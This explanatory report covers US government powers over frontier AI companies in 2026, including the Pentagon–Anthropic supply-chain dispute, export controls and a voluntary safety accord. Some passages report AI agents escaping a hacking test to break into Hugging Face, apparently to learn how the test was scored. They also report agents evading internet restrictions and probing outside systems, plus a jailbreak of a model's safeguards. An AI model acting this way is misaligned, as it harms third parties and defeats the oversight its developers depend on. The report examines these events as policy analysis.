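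*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (AGORA, 2025) required the defence secretary to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and most other members are senior figures such as the deputy heads of the armed services. The committee must forecast the development of AI that could lead to artificial general intelligence, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and write a policy for how the Pentagon would evaluate, adopt and govern such systems. It must also consider how commanders could override AI.

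This is an unusually direct instruction to military leaders to think about AI more advanced than any that exists. The requirement to keep an override is also relevant to loss of control, but only within the Pentagon's own systems. The committee has no authority over what OpenAI or Anthropic trains, and most of its other duties concern military use or foreign adversaries.

In a March 2026 letter focused on the rivalry with China, Republican Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing within 60 days and suggested six topics for the committee (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). One was whether AI could become good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly. People who fear extinction from AI often start from the same possibility. Banks asked whether it could give one country a lasting lead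 and how the United States would notice if China came close, but not whether Americans could control the result.

As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign that the Pentagon had created the committee or that it had met. Both may have happened, because the law does not require the department to announce either step. But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and asked it to meet only once every three months. Its busy members could easily leave the work to subordinates who write an adequate report and avoid the difficult questions.

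The same act orders the Pentagon to assess the major AI systems it already uses by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the definition of a major system excludes those with fewer than 500 users a year and those still in research. Some of the most powerful models might be left out, because the Pentagon may restrict them to a few people. The steering committee must report to Congress earlier, by 31 January 2027, and publish the parts of its report that are not secret. Its mandate ends eleven months later.

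## What powers can the United States use to control an AI company?

Until 2026 the US government dealt with AI companies mostly by paying, advising or asking them. It also has powers to compel them, although Congress wrote most of the laws behind those powers with wars, spies and sanctions in mind. In early 2026 the Pentagon used one of these powers against Anthropic and threatened to use another. It did not ask for a safer model, but for fewer limits on how it could use one.

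### Soft nationalization

In 2024 the AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted that the US government would gain control over frontier AI by adding one power after another while the companies stayed privately owned. They called this soft nationalization and presented it as a prediction rather than a recommendation.

Cheng and Katzke mainly argued that the government could get nearly everything it wanted for less than full public ownership would cost. They thought full ownership unlikely because American officials generally believe that private competition produces innovation, and would expect the country to lose its lead after a takeover. It would also be hugely expensive. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI laboratories were closely tied to the rest of their businesses. The price has risen since then. Anthropic alone was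 worth almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

They listed thirteen sets of policy levers, which fall into four groups:

- **Management.** The government could station permanent liaisons in a laboratory, much as nuclear regulators keep resident inspectors at power plants. It could also appoint directors, approve executives or merge a company's AI teams into a federal agency.
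- **Operations.** It could require reports on large training runs, then approval in advance, then licences. It could cap computing power, vet customers or ban some kinds of research.
- **Security.** It could require security clearances, restrict researchers' travel, classify their work, or demand a switch that lets an agency shut down a running system.
- **Ownership.** It could buy a small stake, hold a "golden share" with a veto over major decisions, or buy the whole company.

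Three invented scenarios show what might lead the government to use these powers. In the first, China and Saudi Arabia lure away top researchers with huge salaries, and the US government responds with travel restrictions, liaisons and research money. In the second, American intelligence learns that China has built swarms of autonomous drones. The government then puts its own people on company boards, requires clearances and makes the laboratories do military work. In the third, a biotech start-up's AI system makes it easy to design extremely lethal viruses. The government buys the company, takes over its staff and bans similar research elsewhere.

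The first two scenarios are about rivalry and the third is about misuse. Cheng and Katzke list loss of control among the outcomes that would worry officials, but none of their scenarios starts with it. They also expected that the United States would not slow frontier AI without an international agreement that includes China.

Soft nationalization is a broad label that covers both bans on research and ordinary contracts, which hardly amount to control. Some of the precedents are also weaker than they look. When the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 and of General Motors in 2009, all three were close to collapse and in no position to refuse. A profitable AI company could challenge the government in court, so it matters which of these measures the law already allows.

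### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of their other business, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. It also lets the government demand information about an industry, and President Biden used that power in 2023 to make AI companies report large training runs. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warned Anthropic that he might use the Act to make the company supply its models without restrictions.

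A priority order normally determines which customer gets a product first. Hegseth wanted to change Anthropic's terms of sale, and it is unclear whether the Act allows that. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the customer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on military use were regular terms, since it had always attached them. The Pentagon could have replied that the regulations don't protect limits on how a customer uses a product. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court had to decide the question.

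The Act does not let the government take over a company. The original version allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills on his own authority to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so.

### Export controls on models

American export controls have mostly covered chips, but in its last days the Biden administration tried to extend them to models. A January 2025 rule required a licence to send much of the world the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It exempted models whose weights anybody could download. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

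An export rule applies only when model weights or know-how reach foreigners. This can happen inside the United States, because export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export. A broad rule could therefore disrupt laboratories that depend on foreign researchers. But it would not limit what a company could train if the company kept its weights in the country and away from its foreign staff.

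### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows a president who declares a national emergency to block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. Biden relied on it when he proposed requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. He also used it to stop Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop certain AI systems.

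The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States, so it is a poor fit for a dangerous model that an American company trains at home, unless officials could point to foreign money, customers or spies. The Act also exempts personal communications and the exchange of information. In 2020 federal judges relied on those exceptions when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. An AI company whose product consists largely of text would probably argue that the exceptions cover it too.

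### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep an invention secret if publishing the patent application might harm national security. A secrecy order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely. Inventors can claim compensation for losses the order causes, but they risk prison if they disclose the invention. The government briefly used this power against two cryptographers in 1978.

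Thousands of these orders are in force. Because they are secret, outsiders cannot rule out that an AI developer has received one. But the orders apply to inventions for which somebody seeks a patent, so an AI company can avoid them by keeping its training methods as trade secrets. An order restricts publishing and patenting a method, but it would not stop the company from using the method to train its next model.

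### Supply-chain risk designations

Two laws let the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive government systems. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 because it feared that global supply chains left military networks open to attack. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or otherwise subvert it in order to spy on it or disrupt it.

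The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains the limits on the secretary's power to exclude a supplier. He may keep the supplier out of systems used for purposes such as intelligence, commanding forces or operating weapons. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The law does not let him exclude the supplier from other agencies or order defence contractors to stop all business with it.

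The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the legal blog Notice & Comment calls "rarely used". It also mentions sabotage and malice, but it refers to any person who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, a difference in wording that later decided a case.

Officials had normally reserved the "supply-chain risk" label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. In March 2026, Hegseth applied it to Anthropic under both laws.

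### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and signed a contract with it in July 2025. Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills with no human involved. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude.

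In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI. The Pentagon insisted on a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

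On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation, adding that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. But the formal letter, dated 3 March, covered only procurement for national security systems. On the morning the letter arrived, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks, emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

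#### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier decide, though it denied wanting to do the two things that Anthropic prohibited. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, WFMD reported.

Michael made the security argument in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, leaving the Pentagon dependent on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that the company wanted a role in approving operations. He later said that its leaders had told a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander would have good reason to dislike having to make that call.

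In November 2026 Michael described restrictions well beyond the two that Anthropic had defended in the talks. Freedom Bunker quotes him telling CNBC that Anthropic's terms prohibit "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, and that the military's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers.

#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's case was partly technical. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that the law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible, so a promise to act lawfully would leave some of it unrestricted. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

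If the Pentagon and Anthropic both meant what they said, the limits made little immediate difference to either, and their disagreement was about the future. Under "all lawful uses", a later defence secretary could change the policy, and the permitted uses would change whenever the law did. Written limits would let a company hold the government to its present intentions, even in a war that nobody foresaw at signing.

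#### The courts

Anthropic sued on 9 March in California and in Washington, D.C., because challenges under the two supply-chain laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for the company on four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. She also permanently blocked the designation under section 3252, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

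Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. She also found that the security argument rested on a misunderstanding of the technology. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. To change it, the company must supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. By then, the government had largely dropped its claim about hidden access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people cannot inspect.

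She thought Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was inconsistent with the designation, because the threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and the designation implied that it was a danger to it. The two can be compatible, since a government that depends on a supplier may distrust it for that reason. But an official who really feared sabotage would be unlikely to force the company to supply more software.

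The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one private company during a war, at a time when the United States was fighting Iran. On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing national security work (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but said the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

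The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, disagreed. She thought a supplier that is open about its limits and enforces them is not the kind of danger the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

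The two courts could disagree about the designation because the laws use different words. Their findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that the government was retaliating against Anthropic's public statements, while the majority in Washington saw no causal connection and attributed the designation to the failed negotiations. Michael's memo supports Lin's conclusion, since it lists the company's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press among the reasons its risk level had gone up.

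#### Where matters stand

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling in Washington does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government or stop contractors from using Claude in unrelated business. However, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that it will be unclear whether tasks such as office administration count as work for the department.

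On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought this one probably would, because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

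#### Dean Ball's criticism

Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, argued that the Pentagon should simply have cancelled the contract, and that its threat endangered private property in general. He joined Dwarkesh Patel and several think tanks in a brief supporting Anthropic.

Lin also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. She ruled that the ban on all dealings with Anthropic went beyond the law, which supports Ball's view that Hegseth lacked the power to impose it. The ruling in Washington gives some support to Ball's wider warning. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send its staff into a war zone without enough protection could now also count as a supply-chain risk.

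Ball's prediction that the threat would make it more expensive for AI companies to raise money has held up less well, given what investors paid for Anthropic's shares in November. The California ruling, which removed the most damaging measure, may have reassured them. The dispute also weakens the idea, which Ben Thompson raised in March, that a company in Anthropic's position must either submit or be destroyed, since neither had happened nine months later.

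#### Fewer limits, not more safety

The Pentagon never asked Anthropic to test its models more thoroughly, slow down or keep better control of them. Michael feared that the company would control the model against the Pentagon's wishes, not that nobody would control it. His memo does describe AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warn of hidden biases, which is language that people worried about loss of control might use. But if officials had thought that opaque models were too dangerous for military use, they would have had the same reason to exclude every other supplier's models. Instead, they required those suppliers to allow all lawful uses.

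The ruling in Washington could discourage safeguards. As evidence of risk, the majority cited the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude to stop it from doing certain tasks. Developers use similar methods to stop their models from helping to make biological weapons. The Pentagon has no obvious reason to object to that safeguard in public products, but a company that wants defence contracts now has a reason to build fewer refusals into what it sells to the military.

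In November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court not to rehear the Anthropic case, citing the company's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

### Stopping a training run

None of these laws clearly lets the government stop a company from training a model on the grounds that the model might be dangerous. Supply-chain designations control what the government buys. Export controls and emergency economic powers require a foreign connection, and secrecy orders require a patent application.

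The Defense Production Act comes closest to giving the United States control over an AI company. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the president might use the Act's power over materials and facilities to reserve computing resources for a government project. This could leave other companies without enough chips for a frontier training run, effectively banning such runs outside the project. She notes that a literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

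The Act lets the president control the civilian market for a material only if he finds that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. This might be true of advanced chips if the government wanted them for its own AI, but it would be much harder to argue if the government wanted the chips to stand idle. The Act might therefore let a president stop other people's training runs to start his own, but it offers little help to one who thinks nobody should go ahead.

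Judges might accept a stretched reading of the law in an emergency, as the court in Washington did to some extent during the war with Iran. But Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic within a month. If the government halted a company's training run, a court might let it resume just as quickly, unless officials had much better evidence of danger than Michael's memo. To be able to stop training reliably, the government would need a new law, such as the licensing system that Gladstone AI proposed in 2024.

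### A central government project

In the strongest form of control, the government runs the development of advanced AI itself. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed such a project first among its recommendations, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI).

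The commission wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the defence secretary give AI supplies the highest priority rating for defence orders. It did not propose public ownership, so its plan was closer to soft nationalization than to the Manhattan Project. The commission did not make the project conditional on being able to control the resulting AI. Congress did not include such a project in the defence act of 2025, which only created the Pentagon committee to study advanced AI.

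Hastings-Woodhouse asks what would make a central project less dangerous if the government decided to have one. She takes no position on whether it should, and based her seven proposals partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance:

1. **Reporting.** Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after every set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Staff could object anonymously through a representative.
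2. **Pauses.** Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency stop. At fixed checkpoints, the project could continue only after making a positive case that the next stage was safe.
3. **A board.** Congress would give a group of technical experts binding authority over major decisions, such as whether to train a new model or give a system more permissions.
4. **Auditing.** Internal auditors would examine how the project handled risk. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
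5. **Geopolitics.** A specialist division would follow rivals' progress and prepare for events such as the theft of weights, a military threat or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
6. **Verification.** Engineers would develop ways to check that countries were keeping to a future agreement on limiting AI, possibly through controls inside the chips.
7. **Automated research.** The board would limit how much authority AI systems had when they helped to develop their successors.

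For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to get critical news to the president. In its first year, it cut the time a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. Speed could matter because a model might escape, or help build a more dangerous one, before its training is finished.

The board could refuse a training run because of the danger, a power that is missing from existing law. But it could refuse only runs inside the project. Private companies could continue with similar runs unless the government had also cut off their computing power or Congress had banned such runs.

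The project's purpose could also weaken the board. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that keeping autocratic states from dominating the world with AI should be a key American priority, but she wants the project's leaders to be able to give up the race if they find strong evidence that they cannot build AGI safely. The commission's version of the project is meant to win the race, so a board that voted to stop would be voting against the project's purpose. Congress would have to give the board its powers at the start, before billions of dollars and the leaders' careers depended on the next training run.

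## How did Washington respond to the dangerous capabilities and break-ins of 2026?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced models that were alarmingly good at finding flaws in important software, and AI agents from both companies broke into other organizations' computers without human permission. When the US government learned in June that people could get around the safeguards on a newly released model, it acted within days, and its order took the model off the market for almost three weeks. The administration's main response to the break-ins, a voluntary agreement and a task force, took eleven weeks, and the companies decided for themselves whether to pause work.

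### Mythos and the return of testing

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. According to the Indian Express article *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*, the company claimed the model could find severe flaws in "every major operating system and web browser", including one that had gone unnoticed for nearly three decades. Attackers who find such a flaw before the software's maker does can use it to break into computers running the software. Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations so that they could repair important programs first.

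Officials had reason to take Anthropic's claim seriously, even though the company was describing its own product. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Anthropic therefore could not contain the danger by keeping Mythos to itself.

On 5 May, about a month after the announcement, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's policy of innovating fast, without guardrails, to beat China. But the tests still depended on the companies' consent.

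On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that allows the government 30 days to review an AI model. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* attributes the order to concern about Mythos. A draft that Politico published on 22 May would have allowed 90 days. PPC Land cites a consultant, Craig McDonogh, who says Trump had been due to sign that draft but postponed it after objections from the industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI.

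Under the White House order, a review works as follows:

1. The director of the NSA uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on would qualify.
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

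Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Cyber-defence officials were to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. These are sensible precautions against hackers, because small organizations often lack the staff to handle many newly discovered flaws at once.

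The order does much less about AI that acts against its makers' wishes. Its procedure covers models based only on their hacking ability, so a model that was very good at deceiving its overseers but mediocre at hacking would not be covered. Trump also added a clause that bars using the procedure to require a licence for developing or releasing models.

Officials had 60 days to design the procedure. In early August they went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it, according to Fortune (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Officials have a good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on them, but their reason for not telling the public what happens when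 a model turns out to be dangerous is less clear.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In the second week of June, Anthropic launched two models built on the same underlying system, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version for the general public. When its safeguards detected a risky request about hacking or biology, they passed it to a less capable model. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) recounts that a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around such safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government.

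On the afternoon of 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreigner could use either model, wherever they were. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not shut out only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, although the government had not ordered it to cut off Americans.

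Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the jailbreak justified the directive. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company said it had received only a verbal description of the jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that no developer could release anything if the government applied this standard across the industry. A senior official told Fox Business that the problem was Anthropic's reaction to the warning, which the official called reckless and said had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

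Both accounts could be true, since a company can respond badly to a minor flaw. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play the flaw down, because it was preparing to go public. The administration had been fighting the company since February. But in the same month the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, which suggests that officials were worried about the models' abilities and not just pursuing a grudge.

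#### A new use of export law

Export controls had seemed useful only for keeping chips, weights or technical knowledge away from foreigners. But Lutnick treated remote use of a model as an export, even though the weights stayed on American computers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that he relied on two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

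Mayer Brown, a law firm, considers the letter unprecedented. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised companies that giving people remote access to software was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, a bill that would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The department withdrew the directive before the end of the month, leaving unsettled whether existing law lets it control remote access.

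A rule based on nationality was also badly suited to the danger. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak as a foreign spy, while a foreign engineer at Anthropic who might have helped repair the safeguards lost access to the model. Lutnick's letter kept American criminals out as well, but only because Anthropic shut the models down completely.

#### From a ban to approval

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 and let Anthropic's foreign staff work with it again. He did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5 until 30 June, when he wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as Hadas Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

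The word "approve" is striking because less than a month earlier Trump had signed an order that rejected compulsory approval of new models. The law had not changed, but every developer now knew that the government could take a product away from customers after release, which makes a voluntary review before release hard to refuse. OpenAI agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6 but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

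The case is the best evidence from 2026 for people who expect the national security state to take charge of AI. Officials acted within days, used a power that many lawyers doubted they had, and overruled one of the country's most valuable companies. But they were trying to stop people, especially foreigners, from misusing a product. The letter disrupted Anthropic's foreign employees' work on the two models, but it did not require the company to stop training new ones.

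### OpenAI's "Critical" model

In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, would reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in the company's safety rules. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began giving the model to selected customers. It limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers and trained the public version to refuse advanced hacking requests.

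There is no public record of an order like the one against Fable 5, possibly because OpenAI consulted the government first, as it had with GPT-5.6. If so, the administration's new procedure may have worked by persuading a company to limit a dangerous model before hackers could use it. Outsiders cannot confirm this while the procedure is secret. They can see that OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical", judged that its own model met it and announced the limits on access.

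### The break-ins

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that the agents were probably its own and had escaped from a test of hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack. Its investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

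AI companies soon disclosed other cases. At the end of July Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. It reported a fourth case in September. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

These cases show that models will sometimes attack outsiders without being asked, which many sceptics had treated as a distant possibility. None of them was a loss of control in the strict sense, because the companies could still stop their agents.

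The government often heard about such cases late. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that companies often disclosed break-ins weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. Part of Washington's delay was therefore the companies' fault, but it also resulted from relying on companies to volunteer bad news about themselves.

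#### Who investigated

On 26 August, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research published reports on the Hugging Face attack, as did OpenAI. The non-profits could question OpenAI and examine its records, but unlike a prosecutor or a Senate committee, they could not force it to hand anything over.

Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, more than seven weeks after the company identified its agents. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. If so, the break-in did not prompt the investigation, though it may have given the FTC more to investigate.

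#### Who paused

The companies voluntarily stopped some of their own work. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, such as programs that let a model act on a computer. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably kept to its authorized tasks in internal tests.

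These decisions cost money and delayed products, so they are better evidence of concern than a public statement. They also show that a leading laboratory can interrupt its work without a law or court order. But OpenAI alone could decide when its safeguards were good enough to resume work, and its competitors did not have to stop.

### Calls for a slower pace

Some executives wanted the government to step in. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must "pace the frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating how fast companies advance and seeking international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general aim and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not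 need to slow down, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

Trump dismissed the calls for regulation. In mid-September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and at the end of the month he vowed never to "stifle" the technology. He argues that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the industry's warnings about existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, according to Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. He thinks the people at the laboratories have to accept responsibility and find solutions.

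Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and helps to lead its new AI task force, said there was "no magical kill switch", since a slowdown in America would not stop its adversaries from continuing (quoted in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). This is a serious objection to a long pause by one country. It is a weaker objection to a short pause if Trump was right when he told executives on 29 September, "We have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead." With a bigger lead, America would give up less by using a few months of it to make models easier to control.

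Telling laboratories to take responsibility, as Bessent did, also does not help a company that would slow down if its rivals did the same. Amodei and Altman were asking for help with coordination, which a government can provide by requiring every developer in the country to follow the same rule.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, after a White House lunch, six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge, with Trump. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei and Zuckerberg. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, the accord calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what models can do and how they behave. Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing in May, did not sign. Trump called the pledge "morally binding",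 but it seems to have no legal force.

CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) describes the Accord as having four layers of controls and audits. On 3 December officials met the signatories to set dates for some of them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the companies agreed to do:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce a process for checking alignment in critical areas, so that models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways".
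- **By 31 January 2027**, each company is to have minimum standards for these internal controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is keeping to the Accord.

The Accord addresses loss of control more directly than any other measure Washington arranged in 2026. Its wording about unexpected access describes what happened at Hugging Face. The dates and the outside auditor also make it more concrete than many earlier promises. But the first deadline falls more than five months after the break-in, and the companies will choose and pay the auditors themselves.

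Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, yet audits still restrain them, largely because executives can face prosecution for publishing false accounts. The Accord created no comparable legal penalty for a company that hires a weak auditor or continues despite a worrying report. Kupor has suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials can still verify and enforce compliance. That would be a considerable improvement, but it was an idea for the task force to consider, not a term of the agreement.

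### The Super Intelligence Force

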